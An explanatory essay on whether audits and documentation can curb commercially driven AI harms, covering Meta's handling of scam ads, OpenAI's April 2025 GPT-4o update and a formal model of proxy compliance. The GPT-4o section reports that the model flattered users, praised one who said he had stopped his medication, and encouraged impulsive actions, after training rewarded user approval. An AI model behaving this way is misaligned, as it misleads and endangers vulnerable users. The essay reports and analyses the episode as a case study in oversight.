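# Can Auditing and Documentation Constrain Commercially Driven AI Harms?

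## What the safeguards are and which harms are commercially driven

Documentation and auditing are two of the main ways companies and lawmakers try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Documentation is the written record a company makes of a system and its risks. An audit is a structured check of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Accounting and aviation relied on both long before AI companies did, and several AI laws now require one or the other.

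Some AI harms continue because stopping them would take money or time, or lose the company revenue or users. A safeguard against such harms has to work on a company that has a reason to leave them alone and holds most of the evidence. According to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), AI providers typically control the training data, the test protocols, the logs of red-team exercises (in which testers attack a system to find its weak points) and the terms of outside access. Outsiders often cannot rerun a company's safety tests, and an audit may cover only the data and metrics that the company has agreed to.

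Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), counted 149 reported AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents. The totals combine errors, fraud and harms that result from how a product makes money, so they don't measure the last group separately.

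### The basic terms

Companies write their own documentation, which takes several forms. A system card, which a company publishes alongside a model, gives test results and known risks. A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong and what the company plans to do about it. A technical file holds engineering detail, usually for a regulator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing, which are conflated in everyday usage. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it, such as counting how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit can include both but is more systematic. A qualified party examines records, technology and claims to assure others that information is accurate or that a company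 meets a standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit similarly. Its draft standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025) describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it fulfils the audit criteria, which are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. If the criteria do not include manipulation of users, an auditor can do flawless work and report nothing about manipulation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds the condition that the auditor must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. This condition separates an external audit from a risk assessment.

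Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation conforms to a standard. The American National Standards Institute's guide *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained* includes ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, among its examples. Such a certificate covers how a company organises its AI work but does not establish whether a given chatbot harms its users.

Audits also differ by who carries them out. A first-party audit is internal, done by the company's own staff or by consultants acting for it. The literature disagrees about how payment affects the definitions of second- and third-party audits. ISO defines a second party as someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier, and third parties as independent bodies such as certifiers and government agencies. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical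 of the technology industry's power, classes hired firms such as Deloitte and PwC as second parties. It reserves "third party" for journalists, researchers and others who have no contract with the company, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinction. A certifier paid by the company it audits is therefore a third party under ISO's definition but a second party under AI Now's. ISO's definition has the advantage of separating the auditor's position from the source of its payment. It treats an audit as third-party if the auditor is outside the company and its business partners, whoever pays for it, so the label alone doesn't show whether the auditor has a conflict of interest.

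Independent auditors have tended to get less access than internal ones. Internal auditors can read internal documents, but outsiders have reason to doubt their independence. Third-party auditors may have to rely on public data, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out. Brundage and colleagues want to end this trade-off by giving independent auditors deep and secure access to non-public information.

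Layered oversight means several checks on the same system, such as internal review, an outside auditor, a regulator and the courts. One reason for layers is that no single check covers everything. For example, an audit of the company that trained a model cannot establish how the model will behave in a particular hospital, so Brundage and colleagues would combine such audits with assessments in each sector and place of use.

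### One product, from design to update

Suppose a company plans a free chatbot for the general public. Advertising will pay for it, and a memory feature will let it recall what users have told it.

| Stage | Record the company makes | Check that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, intended users, revenue model, first risk assessment | Internal review |
| Training | Sources of data, labelling rules, technical file | Internal audit; outside audit, given access to company files |
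| Release | Test results, system card | Internal evaluation; testing by outsiders |
| Use | Logs, complaints, incident reports | Monitoring; third-party audit; regulator's inspection |
| Update | List of changes, revised risk assessment | Repeat of the earlier tests |

The first row may matter most for harms with a commercial cause. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), participants audited four cases, including an ad-supported chatbot. They found that the chatbot treated users' personal disclosures as targeting data because its revenue model required it. They concluded that auditors who look only at outputs miss such causes, and that an audit must also examine the assumptions, data and incentives that shaped a system before anyone wrote code.

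The EU AI Act already provides a legal basis for keeping records from the training stage, at least for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and medicine. A general consumer chatbot would not normally fall into that class. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) covers the relevant requirements, which are risk management (Article 9), data governance (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11) and logs (Article 12). It also reports that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, since they work on several projects at once in a fast-moving industry. Documentation therefore takes time that developers could spend on getting a product released.

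Once the chatbot is in use, memory makes it a slightly different product for each person. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that the harms of personalised systems arise during interaction, so simulated one-off tests may miss them. Monitoring real use is the obvious remedy, but Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, monitored the AI systems they had deployed. The law has begun to cover systems in use. ChatGPT's search function is now subject to the risk assessments and independent audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

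An audit finding can become obsolete when a company changes the model, the hidden instructions that steer it, or the advertising system behind it. Lifecycle auditing addresses this problem by covering design, training, release, updates and use.

### The test for a commercially driven harm

A harm is commercially driven if preventing it would lower the company's revenue, raise its costs or delay a release, and if it persists at least partly for that reason. The second condition is needed because nearly every repair takes some engineering time, so the first alone would include too many harms. A harm can meet both conditions even if nobody in the company wants it or thinks about it very often.

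The advertising chatbot meets both conditions. If the company stopped using personal disclosures, its advertisements would presumably earn less, and the practice continues because the revenue depends on it. Long sessions are another likely case. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions for children. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to limit sessions itself. The bills also contain penalties for technology companies that harm children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

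Accidents differ from commercially driven harms. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. The manufacturer gained nothing from that answer and would gladly have prevented it. Misuse by outsiders is another category, as when a finance employee transferred $25 million in February 2024 after fraudsters faked the employee's colleagues on a video conference. Williams and Scurrell, who collect both incidents, also describe the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had used an AI companion. Litigants allege that such companions, which their makers optimised for engagement, fostered dependency and discouraged users from seeking help. If so, the same quality that kept users coming back also harmed them, and the case belongs with the commercially driven harms.

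Many harms have both commercial and other causes, including some of those just given. More testing with children in mind might have caught the voice assistant's answer, but such testing takes time. Williams and Scurrell attribute gaps of this sort to competitive pressure, which shortens the search for failures before launch, and to internal test teams made up mostly of adult technical professionals, who do not think of what a child would do. Only the first cause is commercial. Fraud can also be partly commercial, if the maker of a video tool decided against identity checks for fear of losing customers.

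To tell whether a harm was commercially driven, one would need to know how much the company expected prevention to cost and whether that expectation determined its decision. The evidence is in revenue forecasts, product experiments and internal messages. An outsider can establish that a chatbot harmed someone without being able to show why the company didn't change it.

### Desirable and achievable safeguards

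A safeguard is desirable if operating it would reduce harm. It is achievable if an identifiable body has the access, skill, money and legal right (or the company's consent) to operate it now. People who propose AI oversight often argue that a safeguard is desirable but assume that it is achievable.

An outside auditor with continuous access to the imagined chatbot's logs, changes and experimental results could notice in March that a February update had sharply increased late-night use by teenagers. In a yearly review, the auditor reads a selection of documents, interviews staff and reports some months later. If the company updates the chatbot every month, the report describes a version that is several updates old. ISO's draft acknowledges that auditors must generally work from samples because an audit has limited time and resources.

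Continuous access is clearly the better of the two. According to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion that was accurate on the day of an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose findings that lapse automatically when their assumptions fail, periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring in between. But they also set out four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They recommend starting with the lowest level for frontier AI, and describe it as the peak of current practice. Access would not remove every obstacle either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it remains notoriously hard to build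 evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure.

A yearly review is easier to arrange, and weaker. It also gives the company a date by which to be ready.

### Two views of what audits do

Supporters argue that audits create the evidence on which accountability depends. Without them, regulators, courts and customers have little beyond the company's own account, which Brundage and colleagues compare to companies "grading their own homework". Safety staff can face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, but an outside auditor does not answer to the same managers. A company that expects an audit may also invest in safety sooner. Audits could let customers tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims at lower cost.

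Some evidence supports this view. Government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems before release, and developers then dealt with them. This shows that outside testing can find problems, but these developers were evidently willing to fix them, which cannot be assumed when a harm is commercially driven. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a more relevant case, in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for improper use of children's data. It is more relevant because the body that made the finding could also punish the company.

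Critics reply that audits can give companies legitimacy without changing their conduct. This is usually called audit-washing, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes as false assurance that lends credibility to an inadequate system. The general argument is older than AI auditing. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made it in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread into ever more areas of public life. In Power's account, an audit also changes the organisation it inspects. Verma and colleagues quote an earlier formulation, that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations build procedures and records that an auditor can check, the auditor checks them, and everyone takes comfort from the result, whether or not the underlying activity has improved.

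An auditor could correctly confirm that the chatbot company has a risk assessment for targeted advertising, that a committee reviewed it and that the logs are in order, while the targeting continues. The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that audits mostly verify technical performance and do not address the business model, and that companies can absorb procedural duties as a cost of doing business. Where the law does not define harm precisely, whoever performs the audit can limit it to the issues that least threaten the company. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* lends this worry some support. It cites studies suggesting that audits could satisfy New York City's law on automated hiring tools without fully assessing bias. Burnat and Davidson reach a related result with a formal model of what they call proxy compliance, in which a company meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would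 be best for society.

The two camps disagree less about audits than the polemics suggest. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, and that it cannot replace regulation. They even include addiction to AI in an auditor's scope. The AI Now Institute thinks little of broad audits but sees value in narrower inspections, in which a regulator checks a company against a clear standard of harm. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) take a position in between. They argue that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", and that external auditing is better but needs credible standards, which the industry cannot write for itself.

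Whether audits replace stronger measures is still disputed. The AI Now Institute believes they already do, because companies find audits easier to accept than outright bans and legislators find audit requirements easier to pass. Brundage and colleagues present audits as a complement to regulation. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because nobody can observe the laws that legislators would otherwise have passed.

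## How revenue and competition produce AI harms

Evidence that a harm was commercially driven usually stays inside the company, but two cases are well documented. Leaked files cover Meta's handling of scam advertisements, and both OpenAI and its employees have described how the company came to release a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025. At both companies, some existing safeguards detected the problem before the company decided to proceed.

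### Meta's scam advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising. In November 2025 Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal Meta documents in an article that was part of the Pulitzer-winning work listed on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. "Higher risk" scam ads, a narrower group that showed clear signs of fraud, earned about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them every day.

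Meta automates much of this business with AI. One system estimates the odds that an advertiser is a fraudster. Another chooses who sees each ad, so a user who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. Meta also offers advertisers a generative AI tool, Advantage+, that rewrites their ads. Horwitz tested the system by placing ads that asked users whether they wanted a 10% weekly return. The tool proposed ten variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined them, and the original ads reached more than 20,000 users.

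Meta already had a safeguard, its fraud-prediction system, and chose the threshold for acting on it. It banned an advertiser only if the system predicted at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suppose the system correctly gives each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent. About 90 of them are fraudsters, and all 100 keep their accounts. The high threshold protects the ten or so honest advertisers, which is a legitimate aim, but it also preserves Meta's income from the fraudsters.

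Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and in 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which made suspected scammers who fell short of the threshold pay more to win. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but recover part of the lost revenue by earning more from each one. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that later tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the policy reduced harm at some cost to Meta, but it also kept suspects as customers. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. It charged the company more and cut ties only later.

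The most explicit commercial decision was to cap the revenue Meta could lose by acting against questionable advertisers. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted them could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. Higher-risk scam ads earned about $3.5 billion every six months, roughly 26 times the limit.

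The $3.5 billion is what the advertisers paid, while the limit applied to Meta's loss, which can be smaller because another advertiser can buy the space that a banned one leaves. Meta could therefore have removed more than $135 million worth of scam ads without reaching the limit. But the limit also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager's message suggests that staff were meant to treat it as one.

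Meta also weighed enforcement against the fines it expected. In one document, it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, staff noted that the $3.5 billion earned every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily agree to vet advertisers more closely. Stone denied that this was company policy. The $1 billion estimate covered only scam ads, and Meta has since faced far larger sums over other conduct. In 2026 it agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion over harm to young users, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over false statements about privacy, according to the same outlet's *Meta Owes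 $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

Meta disputes the projection that 10.1% of its revenue came from such ads. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. This objection does not apply to the separate $7 billion estimate. Meta also aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. User reports are an uncertain measure, however, because people may stop filing them if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

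Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers comes closest to showing how much more it could have prevented. Chinese companies, which may advertise to foreigners on Meta's platforms, spent over $18 billion on such ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and stopped using some of the measures that had worked, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

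Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, warned that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption there. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through partner agencies with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

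Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company profited from scam ads and helped to create some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The complaint draws on the Reuters reporting and seeks civil penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. California's Santa Clara County and the Consumer Federation of America had filed suits earlier that year. A federal judge dismissed a related proposed class action over AI-assisted investment scams because federal securities law barred the state claims, a reason unrelated to Meta's conduct (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). The European Commission has also made preliminary findings against Meta over scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

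### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied with praise.

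A week after the release, OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

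An example with invented numbers shows how training can produce flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. A user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by the same margin.

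OpenAI then put the update through its usual review.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users; also questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release; no specific test for sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it "slightly off" |
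| A/B test on a small group of users | Ratings, preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", but OpenAI had no release test to check whether a model followed it. Such a test was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

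After the review, OpenAI had to make a commercial decision about whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts disliked it. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that steer the model. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

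*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews about these events with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It agrees with OpenAI's account on the sequence of events but gives a clearer commercial motive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that when several versions of the update were A/B tested, users preferred the responses of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" but not daily return.

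The accounts also differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but the accounts would still differ on whether OpenAI missed the problem or was warned about it and gave more weight to the performance metrics.

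The Times article also makes the rollback look less complete. OpenAI wrote that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going further back would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. In August OpenAI introduced a less validating default model, GPT-5.

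HH is a doubtful example of a commercially driven harm, since it lasted only a few days and users' complaints gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw it. GG fits the definition better. OpenAI kept it in use after learning of the problem because removing it would have made the product worse in ways that customers value. However, the evidence is weaker than in Meta's case. It consists largely of interviews, some of them anonymous, and wanting to keep GG's better maths does not show that OpenAI wanted to keep users dependent.

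### The ChatGPT lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o more generally. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers said they would prove that the company rushed its chatbot to market to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI answered in court that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In November, the plaintiffs in seven more suits alleged that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

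In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). In a separate federal case, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling decided only that the case could run alongside a similar one in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

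State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, but if the cases go forward, courts can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, which would show what it knew and when.

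### From commercial decision to harm

A company can cause harm through the metric it optimises. Daily return, for example, counts a user who finds ChatGPT helpful the same as one who has become dependent on it. OpenAI says people return because the product is useful, which is surely true for many users. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a rise in usage does not show that users are doing well. Daily return remained important to OpenAI after the sycophancy episode. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with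 users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

A company's safety budget limits what it can find and fix. In 2023, while Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality and AI, it told safety staff to restrict their use of computing resources and merely "keep the lights on". Stone said that Meta had greatly increased its anti-scam staff in recent years. Verifying every advertiser's identity would have been a larger expense. Meta's staff expected verification to reduce scams, and the company could have introduced it in any country in under six weeks. Meta estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion worldwide, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue in lost advertising, and decided against it. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is nearly $8 billion, so most of the potential cost was lost sales.

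An early release date leaves less time for checks. According to Georgetown Law's timeline, OpenAI launched a research tool in February 2025 and the model GPT-4.1 in April before publishing their safety reports. On 10 April, about two weeks before the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to shorten, so these cuts do not clearly explain the failure. A delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to follow up the experts' unease.

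People outside the company can also bear the costs of a harm. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US, and the victims bore most of the losses. Meta calculated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, far more than the fines it expected.

Taiwan gave Meta a financial reason to block scam ads. After the company failed to satisfy an earlier law, regulators required it to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan. In the company's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. However, Meta's systems then showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, and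 staff wrote in March 2025 that "this would go for harm as well."

Meta tried to avoid such rules elsewhere. Regulators in Japan judged its progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database that Meta had built to make advertising more transparent. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, so some users did benefit. But the regulators' searches now made the platforms look cleaner than they were. Japan did not require verification, and Meta added the method to its "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators.

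## A formal model of compliance without harm reduction

Japanese regulators judged Meta by searches of its public ad library, and Meta made those searches look clean. In July 2026, Burnat and Davidson published a mathematical model of proxy compliance that shows why a company can profit most by satisfying a visible check while leaving much of the harm in place.

The model has three parties. A vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a hospital or a bank, and a regulator can punish the vendor if the system causes harm, but only with evidence. The vendor first chooses its auditability (how easily others can check the system) and its mitigation (how much harm it prevents). The customer sees both and decides whether to adopt the system and, if so, how closely to monitor it, after which harm may or may not occur.

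The customer adopts only a system that meets a minimum level of auditability, set by a procurement rule or certification scheme. In practice, this might mean a model card and standard test results. Once the customer has tuned the model on its own data and built prompts and software around it, switching vendors is expensive. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from any evidence it finds, so it monitors less.

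### The vendor's payoff

The vendor chooses auditability and mitigation to maximise its payoff, U:

U = aB − ½kₜt² − ½kₑe² − λF × q × (p + Δ)

The first term is revenue. The next two are the costs of auditability and mitigation, each of which rises with the square of its amount, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the chance of harm multiplied by the strength of the evidence and the size of the penalty.

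| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 if the customer adopts the system, 0 if not | 1 |
| B | Vendor's revenue from adoption | Enough to make the sale worthwhile |
| t | Auditability | Vendor's choice |
| t₀ | Required minimum of auditability | 0.2 |
| e | Mitigation | Vendor's choice |
| m | Monitoring | Customer's choice |
| kₜ, kₑ, kₘ | Cost of auditability, mitigation and monitoring | 1 each |
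| θ | Chance of harm without mitigation | 0.6 |
| q | Remaining chance of harm, θ − e (never below 0) | Depends on e |
| p | Chance that auditability and monitoring yield usable evidence | Depends on t and m |
| α, β | How strongly t and m raise p | 1 each |
| Δ | Extra exposure from independent audits | 0 or 1 |
| λF | Penalty scale | 1 |
| s | Customer's switching cost | 9 or 1 |
| κ | Customer's loss if harm occurs | 1 |
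| δ | Share of that loss the customer could recover if switching were free | 1 |

The formula for evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm). With no auditability and no monitoring, p is 0, and it approaches 1 as either increases. The vendor sets t, so it partly controls the chance of its own punishment, but it has no control over independent detection (Δ).

### Why the vendor stops at the required level

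Revenue depends only on whether auditability reaches t₀. Exceeding t₀ brings in no more money, costs more, and gives the regulator more evidence. The customer monitors a little less when the vendor is more open, but Burnat and Davidson prove that the total evidence still rises. The vendor therefore chooses exactly t₀.

If the vendor in the high-switching-cost case of their example raised auditability from 0.2 to 0.3 and left mitigation unchanged, its auditability costs would rise by 0.025 and its expected penalty by about 0.027, with no gain in revenue (author's calculation).

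This result assumes that customers reward nothing above the minimum. If some customers paid more for a vendor they could check thoroughly, as supporters of auditing hope, B would grow with t and the vendor might go beyond t₀.

### How much harm the vendor prevents

The vendor adds mitigation until the next unit would cost as much as it saves. That unit costs kₑe. It saves λF × (p + Δ) in expected penalties, plus a smaller amount, because a customer with less harm to fear monitors less and so produces less evidence against the vendor. Setting the cost equal to the saving gives the equilibrium condition:

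e = (λF ÷ kₑ) × (H + Δ), up to a maximum of θ

H is p plus the saving from reduced monitoring:

H = 1 − exp(−αt₀ − βm) ÷ (1 + βm)

The customer makes a similar calculation, and monitors until the cost of a little more equals what it could expect to recover:

kₘm = κ(θ − e) × δ ÷ (1 + s) × β × exp(−αt₀ − βm)

The switching cost s enters the model only here. A customer with evidence can recover a tenth of its loss at s = 9 and half at s = 1.

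Burnat and Davidson count each harm as a social cost of 1, so the best mitigation for society is the smaller of 1/kₑ and θ. Proxy compliance means that t equals t₀ while e falls short of this best level. They prove that it occurs whenever switching costs are high enough, there is no independent audit, and the required auditability yields too little evidence by itself. Every vendor in the model stops at t₀, so this broad definition covers both a vendor that falls 1% short of the best mitigation and one that does almost nothing. In their diagram of the example, they reserve the label "proxy-dominant" for vendors below half the best level.

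### The worked example

Without mitigation, the system in the example has a 60% chance of causing harm, and the best outcome for society would be for the vendor to prevent all of it. Burnat and Davidson solve the two equations for e and m together in three settings.

| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
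| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the first row, monitoring is 0.03, so exp(−0.2 − 0.03) is about 0.795. Dividing by 1.03 gives 0.77, so mitigation is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 and expected harm is 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37.

The remaining harm in that row is a simple example of commercially driven harm. Preventing it would cost the vendor another 0.154 and save it only 0.076 in expected penalties, although society would avoid harm worth 0.372 (author's calculation).

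Easier switching cuts expected harm by about 27%. The customer monitors more than three times as much, but monitoring started so low that most of the harm remains. Even if switching were free, expected harm would be about 0.21 (author's calculation).

To find how much independent audit would eliminate the harm, consider a vendor that is about to prevent the last of it. The customer has almost nothing left to recover, so monitoring falls to zero. The only evidence the vendor can't avoid, apart from the audit, comes from the required auditability, and this is 1 − exp(−0.2) = 0.181. The vendor will prevent everything if

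1 × (0.181 + Δ) ≥ 0.6

so Δ must be at least 0.419, or about 0.42. Switching costs work only through monitoring, which is zero at this point, so the threshold is the same however hard it is to switch. The third row sets Δ at 1, more than twice what is needed. Easier switching therefore contributes nothing to the zero in that row, and the audit would have achieved it alone.

A stricter requirement can also reduce harm. Burnat and Davidson prove that mitigation rises with t₀, and in the example a minimum of about 0.92 would eliminate harm without any independent audit (author's calculation). In the model, mandatory documentation is useful to the extent that it gives others evidence. If the documents reveal little, α is small and raising the minimum achieves little. Comparing documentation with independent audits in this model is unfair to documentation, because the 0.92 minimum would cost the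 vendor 0.42 in auditability, while audits are treated as free since the welfare measure leaves out the cost of administering policy.

### Audits without penalties

Audit rights, which Burnat and Davidson call the strongest single lever in their model, affect the vendor only through penalties, because Δ is always multiplied by λF in the vendor's payoff. If the penalty scale is zero, the last term vanishes, mitigation is zero and expected harm stays at 0.6, whatever the auditors find. Easier switching doesn't increase mitigation either, because the customer's recourse doesn't appear in the vendor's payoff. Better monitoring affects the vendor only by giving the regulator evidence.

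A low penalty causes a similar problem. Burnat and Davidson describe p + Δ as an index of exposure that need not be a probability, and in the third setting it reaches 1.18. With no upper limit on the index, a large enough audit term can make up for any penalty above zero, however small. But an index of 6 would be hard to interpret in practice, since the probability that an auditor finds a violation can't exceed 1.

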